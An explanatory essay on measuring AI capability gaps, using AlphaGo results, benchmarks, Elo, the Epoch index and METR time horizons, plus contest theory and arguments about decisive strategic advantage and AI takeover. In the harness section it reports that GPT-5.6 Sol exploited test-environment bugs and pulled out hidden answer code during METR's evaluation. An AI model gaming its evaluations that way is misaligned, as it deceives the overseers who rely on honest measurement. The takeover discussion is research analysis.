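# Capability gaps between generations of AI systems, and whether small upgrades can be decisive

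## What is a capability gap, and when is it decisive?

A capability gap is the difference between what two AI systems can do under the same conditions. Gaps appear whenever a developer replaces one model with a better one, or when one company or country gets ahead of another. Many are small, such as getting a few more test questions right, seeing an image more sharply, or answering faster. Some writers on AI policy expect a lead of months between rival states to decide the balance of military power, while others expect such leads to matter little. Both can cite supporting cases, because the size of a gap does not reliably predict its effect on a contest, even where researchers can measure both exactly.

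The board game Go is one such place. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui. AlphaGo's policy network proposes likely moves, and a search plays the promising ones forward and picks among them. The researchers trained several versions of the network, scored each by how often it predicted a human expert's move, and matched each against the version used in AlphaGo. A version given a cruder description of the board predicted 54.7% of the expert moves, against 55.4% for AlphaGo's own, but won only 34% of the games when both used the same search. A bigger version had the highest prediction score, 57.0%, but won only 5% of its games.

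Large increases in hardware could also give almost no advantage. The biggest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 graphics processors and 1,920 ordinary processors, about 60% more of each than the next biggest version, and won 53% of games against it. The margin of error runs from 39% to 67%, so the extra hardware may have given no advantage. Among the smallest versions, a machine with two graphics processors beat a machine with one in 95% of games.

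### Generations, upgrades and gaps

A generation is a developer's main model release, compared with the one before or after it. An upgrade is any improvement in what a system perceives, how it processes that information, or how fast it processes it. One release may include several upgrades. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it called the model a "direct upgrade" to Opus 4.6 and listed gains in software engineering, vision and memory.

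Release order doesn't reliably show how large a capability gap is, or even which model is ahead. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Opus 4.7 still trailed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model available only to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies. Anthropic had also tried ways of reducing Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities in particular during training. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 across a range of benchmarks but was slightly more prone to giving overly detailed harm-reduction advice on controlled substances. A gap on one set of tasks can therefore disappear or reverse on another.

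Keeping test conditions equal also takes care. Opus 4.7 breaks the same text into up to 35% more tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes) than Opus 4.6, so the same token limit can cover less text. It also follows instructions more literally, so a prompt that suited Opus 4.6 can work less well with Opus 4.7. Anthropic advises users to re-tune their prompts and their harnesses (the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools). A test that keeps the old prompt for fairness may understate the newer model's capability.

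The size of a capability gap can depend on the conditions of play, as AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui illustrates. In the five formal games, each player had an hour plus three extra 30-second periods, and AlphaGo won 5–0. In the five informal games, the players had only the 30-second periods, and AlphaGo won 3–2. Ten games are too few to prove that the time limits caused the difference, but the match does not give a single measure of the gap between AlphaGo and Fan Hui.

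### More of the same, or something new

A capability gap between two systems is quantitative if both do the same tasks but one does them better, and qualitative if one can complete a kind of task that the other almost never completes. The same sort of improvement can produce either kind of gap.

Suppose two models extract figures from scanned documents. Model A can read type as small as 7 points, and model B can read type as small as 9. On documents with type sizes spread evenly from 5 to 15 points, A reads 80% and B reads 60%, which is a quantitative gap. On contracts in 12-point type, both read everything. On footnotes in 8-point type, A reads everything and B reads nothing, so anyone who tested the models only on footnotes would conclude that A has an ability that B lacks. The same two-point difference produces all three results, because it affects only type between 7 and 9 points, which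 A can read and B can't.

In a contest, both sides usually try to influence which task they compete on. Model A's owner gains most by steering the contest into the narrow band, which model B's owner gains most by avoiding.

The definition has "practically never" instead of "cannot" because there is no sharp line between what real systems can and can't do. Whether a system practically never succeeds also depends on how many tries it gets. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 tries practically never succeeds if it gets only one. With 1,000 independent tries and a reliable way of recognising a success, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So a gap that is qualitative in a contest with one try can shrink to a difference in the resources needed to succeed when failures use few resources and do little harm.

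### Sensing, perception and processing

Upgrades can change a system's sensing, perception or processing, each of which affects its decisions. Sensing determines what information the system receives, perception determines what it recognises in that information, and processing determines how well and how fast it uses what it has recognised.

Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, or about 3.75 megapixels, which is more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models could take. If a dense screenshot has to be shrunk before it reaches the model, the small print may blur, and the model can't reliably recover it by reasoning.

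Go is an unusually clear example of perception because both players see the whole board, so better sensors would reveal nothing more. Silver and colleagues gave the policy network the stones and the recent order of play, along with facts calculated from the position: how many empty points adjoin each group of stones, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a "ladder" (a running chase across the board) would succeed. These facts gave the network a better description of the position without adding any new information.

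Processing covers both quality and speed, which often conflict. Opus 4.7 has an effort setting, with a new level just below the maximum, that lets users get more reasoning by waiting longer. The same trade-off decided games in AlphaGo. The results below come from Silver and colleagues. Every network played against the match version, so the match version's score is 50% by construction.

| Policy network | Expert moves predicted | Time per evaluation | Games won without search | Games won with search |
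|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stones only | 47.6% | 4.8 ms | 25% | 15% |
| Stones and move history | 54.7% | 4.8 ms | 30% | 34% |
| Match version, with worked-out facts | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| Smaller network, same inputs | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| Larger network, averaging over eight orientations of the board | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

Adding the move history amounts to better sensing, because the stones alone do not contain that information. It raised prediction accuracy by about seven percentage points and the share of games won with search from 15% to 34%. Adding the worked-out facts, an upgrade in perception, raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, a tenth as much, but increased the share of games won by nearly as much, from 34% to 50%.

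The bottom two rows show the effect of speed. The large network was the strongest of the five when it chose moves directly. In the search, it took more than eleven times as long to process each position, so AlphaGo could examine far fewer positions in the few seconds it had for each move. The small network was weaker than the match version on its own, but at least as strong with search. Silver and colleagues report no margins of error for these win rates, and the 53% may well be noise, but a fall from 69% to 5% is hard to attribute to chance.

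### From an upgrade to a lasting advantage

An upgrade puts one side ahead and keeps it there only if the new system is more capable, it performs better on the task that matters, the better performance improves the outcome against a rival, and the advantage lasts. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Improving one component of an AI system can make the whole system weaker. AlphaGo's developers found this when they trained a second policy network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. It won more than 80% of its games against the network trained on human moves, but the full program played better with the human-trained one. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore, while self-play had trained the other network to find the single best move.

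The link between performance and outcome is easier to see when money is at stake. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which large language models and experienced human evaluators ranked business ventures before anyone knew the results. Several models' rankings correlated with the true order nearly twice as strongly as the best human's, and the models captured a disproportionate share of the economic upside. The paper leaves open whether this carries over to other strategic decisions. The result is also hard to apply to a contest between AI systems. An investor with the better forecaster still has to buy into the ventures, and if competitors have a forecaster that is almost as good, they will bid for the same ones, so even an excellent forecast can earn little.

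*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, but turned neither advantage into a lasting capability gap. This is fair evidence that followers catch up, but it doesn't show what a country could do with a gap while it had one.

Large claims for small upgrades are harder to defend than they first appear, because every link in the chain has to hold. Someone who gives each of the four links a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole chain only 24%. But the links are probably not independent. A gap wide enough to win outright may also let the winner keep the loser from recovering, in which case the fourth link is almost certain if the third holds. Much of the argument about powerful AI depends on whether that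 happens.

### Winning a contest and dominating the world

A capability gap is decisive if it is large enough to settle a given contest, so calling a gap decisive means little without naming the contest. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, but the gap that was decisive in Go gave it no advantage in any other contest.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a far higher bar in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a "level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises his argument that a single AI project might get far enough ahead of all others to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals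 were. It contrasts this with the economist Robin Hanson's view that innovation is spread over too many people and places for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world.

How large a gap must be to be decisive also depends on the state of the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Nuclear weapons are one reason. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

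In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's session on Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a rough estimate of how far a team with a billion-dollar budget would be from a decisive advantage. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

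Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reasons from time instead of budgets. He thinks a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI makes change 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to those 30 years. He puts the chance that a single project gets into that position at 30% or more, and describes his reasoning as an argument by analogy, one among many.

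Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be decisive. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels and see no reason why any single level must confer dominance over a rival one level below. A system at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They add that the leader has to stay in control of its own AI, a condition often overlooked in discussions of leads, and that the kind of runaway progress that would quickly open a wide gap also makes losing control more likely.

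The literature contains three views on whether small leads are decisive. The first is that they are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces this view in part to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that after a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and he compared a lead of one to three years to the Coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) takes the opposite view, that "a small lead is usually not enough to gain decisive power", because competitors keep developing strengths of their own. The third view is that the effect depends on the opponent and the contest. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, for example, attributed the Coalition's one-sided victory to the combination of its technology and Iraqi mistakes.

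## How are gaps between AI systems measured?

Whether a small lead decides a contest depends partly on what counts as small. Researchers measure the gap between two AI systems mainly by the percentage of test questions each gets right, a rating calculated from head-to-head results, a combined score from many tests, or the length of the tasks each can finish. These measures usually put the same system ahead but often differ on the size of its lead. A gap that looks very small on one scale can look very large on another.

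### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the simplest score is the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A model that scores 99% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 98%, or 100 in 10,000 tasks instead of 200. A one-point rise from 50% to 51% removes only one mistake in fifty.

Odds show the gap between two AI systems better than percentages do. A score of 98% means 49 right answers for each wrong one, and 99% means 99, so the odds have roughly doubled. They also double when a score rises from 50% to 67%. Whether the doubling matters depends on the task. Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that the last fraction of a percent may be all that counts for an autopilot, while any success rate above zero could be transformative for scientific breakthroughs.

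Lewis argues more broadly that benchmarks are good for ranking models but bad for measuring the distance between them. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. To compare distances, a scale needs a unit that represents the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and a percentage of correct answers has no such unit.

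A benchmark also stops showing gaps once models have mastered it, and researchers then call it saturated. Two models that both score close to 100% may still differ greatly on harder work, just as the two document readers in the earlier example looked identical on contracts in 12-point type. Any remaining difference in their scores is hard to tell from luck, since 98% and 99% on a 100-question test are one question apart. Gaps can also be hidden at the bottom of the scale, where a very weak model and a moderately weak one can both score zero.

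Test designers respond to saturation by building a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with those on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a series of short, disconnected lines with no long-term trend. It also warns that a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is useful, since by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

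### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid the problem of choosing questions by using results between players. If player A's rating is d points above player B's, A's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Only the difference matters, so a rating of 2,000 is not twice as good as 1,000. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise.

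The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and about 120 points doubles them. The odds also multiply along a chain of players. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 points above C, each is favored by a little over 3 to 1 over the next, and A should be favored by 10 to 1 over C even if the two have never met. This prediction can fail if C's style happens to trouble A.

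The biggest version of AlphaGo won 53% of its games against the next biggest, which puts it about 21 Elo points ahead, with a margin of error from 78 points behind to 123 ahead. AlphaGo running on two graphics processors won 95% of its games against AlphaGo running on one, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 points. AlphaGo's 494 wins in 495 games against other Go programs would correspond to a lead of nearly 1,080 points if treated as games against a single opponent. If AlphaGo had won all 495, the formula would have given no finite answer, so Elo ratings can saturate as well.

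Elo suits games because being good at a game and winning it are almost the same thing. Lewis notes that even in games, the rules affect how large a gap appears. The better player wins more reliably in tennis than the better team does in football, and luck matters more in poker than in chess. The best chess programs would almost always draw with each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger.

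Outside games, the rating is harder to interpret. Researchers can treat any comparison as a match, including which of two answers a user prefers or which model scores higher on a coding problem. A model that wins 99.9% of such comparisons has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses item response theory. Educational testers use this theory to place people's ability and exam questions' difficulty on one scale. The ECI treats each AI model as a test-taker and each whole benchmark as a single question.

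The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level of difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the benchmark scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. This is the Elo formula with different units and an added slope, and with the benchmark as the opponent.

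Only the scores are known at the start, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce them. This works only if the tests overlap in which models took them. Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while a new model scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. With slopes of 1, the medium test places the new model two units above the old one. The new model's 50% on the hard test means that the test's difficulty equals the new model's capability, so it is also two units above the old model. The old model never took the hard test, but it would score about 12% on it.

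The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) records that Epoch fixed them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the index's first scale, according to Lewis. So only differences between scores are meaningful, and a score of 150 does not mean a system is 15% more capable than one at 130.

Lewis doubts even the differences between scores. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same amount of progress as a rise from 73% to 88%, on every benchmark, but other curves fit the data about as well. The choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look like acceleration, and he thinks this may explain some of the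 speed-up that both the ECI and METR's time horizon show from 2024. The method can correct for differences in how sharply tests separate models only if its assumption about the curve is right.

A more ordinary problem is a shortage of data. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a similar scale and found only ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones and still separate the recent ones. The scale's measurement error is also "far from uniform" across models. A difference of a few points is therefore more reliable between two thoroughly tested models than between two models with a handful of scores each.

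The index can also measure how fast AI systems improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The calculation included unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The gap between the best public models may therefore differ from the gap between the best models their developers have.

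### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure uses a more concrete unit, human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours in minutes.

METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each model on the same tasks and records how often the model succeeds. For each model, it fits a logistic curet to success against the logarithm of task length, measured in human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as σ(α(log h − log t)), where h is the horizon. This has the same form as the ECI equation, with human time in place of difficulty.

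Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes, meaning it completes half of 60-minute tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task gets half as long. It will complete 67% of 30-minute tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is then 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, and this shorter figure is more useful to someone who needs reliable work.

No single benchmark had questions easy enough for the earliest models and hard enough for the latest, so METR combined three. One has 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. On this combined scale, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists task lengths of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude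 Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

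Using hours as the unit of capability leads to odd results too. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Lewis points out that, measured in hours, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing combined. Yet he estimates that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing only about six percentage points more of METR's tasks. The same results can therefore look like steady growth in percentages or explosive growth in hours, and the data don't determine which picture is right.

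### The same period on several scales

How large a gap looks depends heavily on the measure. OpenAI's September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 167 on the ECI, 17 points above GPT-5 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best score of any leading model was 0.50%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

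On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports a much smaller gap between GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier 2026 model, and Astra. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates up to October of how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.50% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% (Astra, September 2026) |
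| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (Astra) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

On the ECI, the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra look like more of the same: 17 points, against the 20 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On ARC-AGI-3, half that time took the best model from almost nothing to well over half. The slope in the ECI's equation shows how both can be true. On a benchmark with a slope of 6, one unit of capability can raise a score from 0.5% to 67%. With a slope of 1, the same unit never adds more than about 25 points. (These slopes are illustrations, not estimates for ARC-AGI-3.)

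ARC-AGI-3 scores probably move abruptly because of how the test is designed. Models score higher when they solve a level in fewer actions, and ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. A modest gain in understanding can therefore turn many near-zero results into near-perfect ones.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 also took more than one step, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in between. From Sol to Astra, scores rose 55 points on ARC-AGI-3, 7 on OSWorld 2.0, and 6 on the composite index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models. The 6-point gain brought Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", but the results together most likely reflect a series of ordinary improvements in general capability and one large improvement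 in working out unfamiliar rules. A composite index would dilute that one skill among many, so the ARC-AGI-3 gain would be a better guide to a contest that depended on that skill.

Systems with equal scores can also differ in cost or speed. Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, and it scored higher than Sol on OSWorld while taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with Sol's 75. Those differences could matter more than the score when each side has a fixed budget or a deadline.

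OpenAI's research tasks also suggest that AI is less capable than the time horizon implies. In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete half of METR's 12-hour tasks, whereas in October OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The two sets of tasks are not comparable, and METR's are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites this difference as evidence that extrapolating from METR's chart or the ECI greatly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do. That is a fair objection to using the time horizon to forecast performance on real work, but it does not undermine METR's ranking of the models.

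### Harnesses, cheating and a shortage of long tasks

The 62.7% is one of two scores that ARC Prize published for Astra. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort.

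| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, scores are also close to the test's maximum, so the six reasoning effort settings look almost the same, although on the Standard harness they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

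Comparing scores across harnesses can therefore create or enlarge a gap. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, called Standard. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same comparison. Sol would also have scored higher with a better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies the settings as retained reasoning and condensed conversations. If the tripling applies to the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%, still far behind Astra.

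Either harness can be justified. The Standard harness keeps conditions equal, as the definition of a capability gap requires. But a real opponent would use the best harness it could get, so its rival would face that combination of model and software.

How evaluators score cheating can change which of two AI systems appears more capable, as well as the size of the gap. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and broke task rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counts these attempts as failures, its usual practice, Sol's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes,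 the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* observes that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The last figure is more than ten times higher. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

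Estimates for the strongest models are imprecise, even without cheating, because there are too few long tasks. To locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model passes and some that it fails, and Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the model's 12-hour estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was about five hours, so the improvement between the two models could be anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold. Estimates for weaker models can also be imprecise. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

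Trends are less sensitive to measurement error than individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that shifts every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratio between two models unchanged, so it undermines a claim that a model can do a day's work more than a claim that one model's horizon is twice as long as another's. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the ratios too, but the analysis had no data to test this.

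METR released new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can restore some of the precision lost at the top of the scale. Judgment is harder to measure on any of these scales, because people have to decide what counts as success.

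### From a score to a result against an opponent

Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of METR's original tasks involved other autonomous agents, and that METR acknowledged that competing with other agents would probably make tasks harder. Any benchmark on which each model works alone has the same limit, because it measures how well a model handles a fixed problem, whereas an opponent adapts, hides information and looks for weaknesses. Elo ratings are based on results against opponents, but they measure performance only in the game that produced those results.

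The match format alone can greatly change the measured gap between two models. If the two models that score 98% and 99% answer the same question, and their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong about 97% of the time, and the round is a draw. If a match is one round and a draw counts as half a win, the better model's expected score is 50.5%, a lead of less than 4 Elo points. If they keep playing until one is right and the other wrong, the better model wins about 67% of matches, a lead of about 120 points.

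## When does a small edge produce a large difference in outcome?

The match between the 98% and 99% models shows that the rules of a contest can matter as much as the gap between the contestants. Economists and military analysts have written formulas that relate an edge in strength to the outcome of a contest. These formulas give widely different results for the same small edge because they are based on different assumptions about luck, repetition and how losses build up.

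### The contest success function

A contest success function turns two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used the most common version in 1980 to study lobbying. If the two sides have strengths x and y, the first side's chance is

p = x^m/(x^m + y^m).

The exponent m sets how strongly an edge affects the chance of winning. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls it the decisiveness parameter. The formula assumes that one side always wins and that only the ratio of strengths matters, so 110 against 100 gives the same odds as 11 against 10. Equal sides each have a 50% chance, whatever m is.

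If one side is 10% stronger, its odds of winning are 1.1^m to 1. That is 1.1 to 1 when m is 1, about 2.6 to 1 when m is 10, and about 17 to 1 when m is 30.

| Edge in strength | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 52% | 57% |
| 10% | 52% | 72% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Between nearly equal sides, each extra 1% of strength adds about m/4 percentage points to the chance of winning. (The Elo formula is the same function with m built into the scale, since a rating is a logarithm of strength.)

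The value of m depends on how strength is measured, so it means little unless the measure is stated. Consider again the 98% and 99% models, which play until one is right and the other wrong. The better model wins 67% of the time. If strength means the share of questions answered correctly, the better model is only 1% stronger and m is about 69. If strength means the number of questions per mistake, it is twice as strong and m is about 1. People who disagree about whether a small edge decided the contest may only be using different measures of strength.

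### Luck, hiding and refusing to fight

Luck is the main thing that lowers m. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys the ways of deriving Tullock's formula. One derivation multiplies each side's strength by a random factor and gives the prize to the side with the higher product. If the random factors follow a particular bell-like curve with a long upper tail, the result is exactly Tullock's formula, and a higher m means that luck varies less. At m = 10, a typical swing of luck changes a side's performance by about 13%, so luck often outweighs a 10% edge. At m = 30, the typical swing is about 4%, so luck seldom outweighs that edge. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery, and as m approaches infinity, the stronger side always wins.

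Some contests that look like tests of skill have a low m. Suppose two firms each run independent experiments in search of a new design, and the firm that finds the best one gets a patent. Jia and colleagues describe a proof that this is Tullock's contest with m = 1. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best design, so a firm that runs 110 experiments against a rival's 100 wins 52% of the time.

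The same game can have a different m at different levels of strength. If we measure AlphaGo's strength at Go by the amount of hardware it ran on, its results imply an m of about 4 between one graphics processor and two. Between its two biggest versions, they imply an m of only about 0.3, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Decisiveness also depends on whether the weaker side can hide or refuse to fight. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that under Tullock's formula a side that commits nothing loses everything, while in real wars a country that surrenders usually keeps something, because the victor finds it costly to locate and extract all the spoils. He proposed a rival formula based on the difference between the two strengths:

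p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y))),

where k plays the part of m. With k = 0.04, a strength of 110 against 100 gives a 60% chance, 11 against 10 gives 51%, and 1,100 against 1,000 gives 98%. Tullock's formula would give the same answer for all three. A side that commits nothing against 100 still has a chance of about 2%, or can expect to keep 2% of the prize, since either formula can describe shares as well as chances.

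Under the second formula, it can also be rational to give up. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and each unit of effort costs 1. The side that values the prize more commits about 66 units and the other commits none. Neither could do better by changing its effort alone, and the side that gave up still expects 6.7% of the prize. Under Tullock's formula, neither side gives up entirely, because if one side did, the other could win with almost no effort, and a little effort from its rival would then be worthwhile. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* extends the analysis to many players and finds that, with high or intermediate levels of luck, at most one of them makes any effort.

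Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference formula to fit contests with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Hwang fitted both formulas to seventeenth-century European battles and the Second World War, and found no consensus on which is more plausible. According to Jia and colleagues, the data help little because researchers can rarely observe effort and have no good way to add morale and logistics to a count of troops, and because the competing formulas give nearly identical predictions over the range that most data cover. Anyone who gives a value of m for the rivalry between AI developers is therefore guessing, although one can reasonably argue about whether the rivalry has the features that push m up or down.

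### Repeated rounds

Repetition is the most dependable way to make a small edge decisive, because luck tends to average out over many rounds while the edge persists. A side with a 55% chance of winning each round wins a best-of-3 series 57% of the time, a best-of-11 63%, and a best-of-101 about 84%, and it almost never loses a best-of-1,001.

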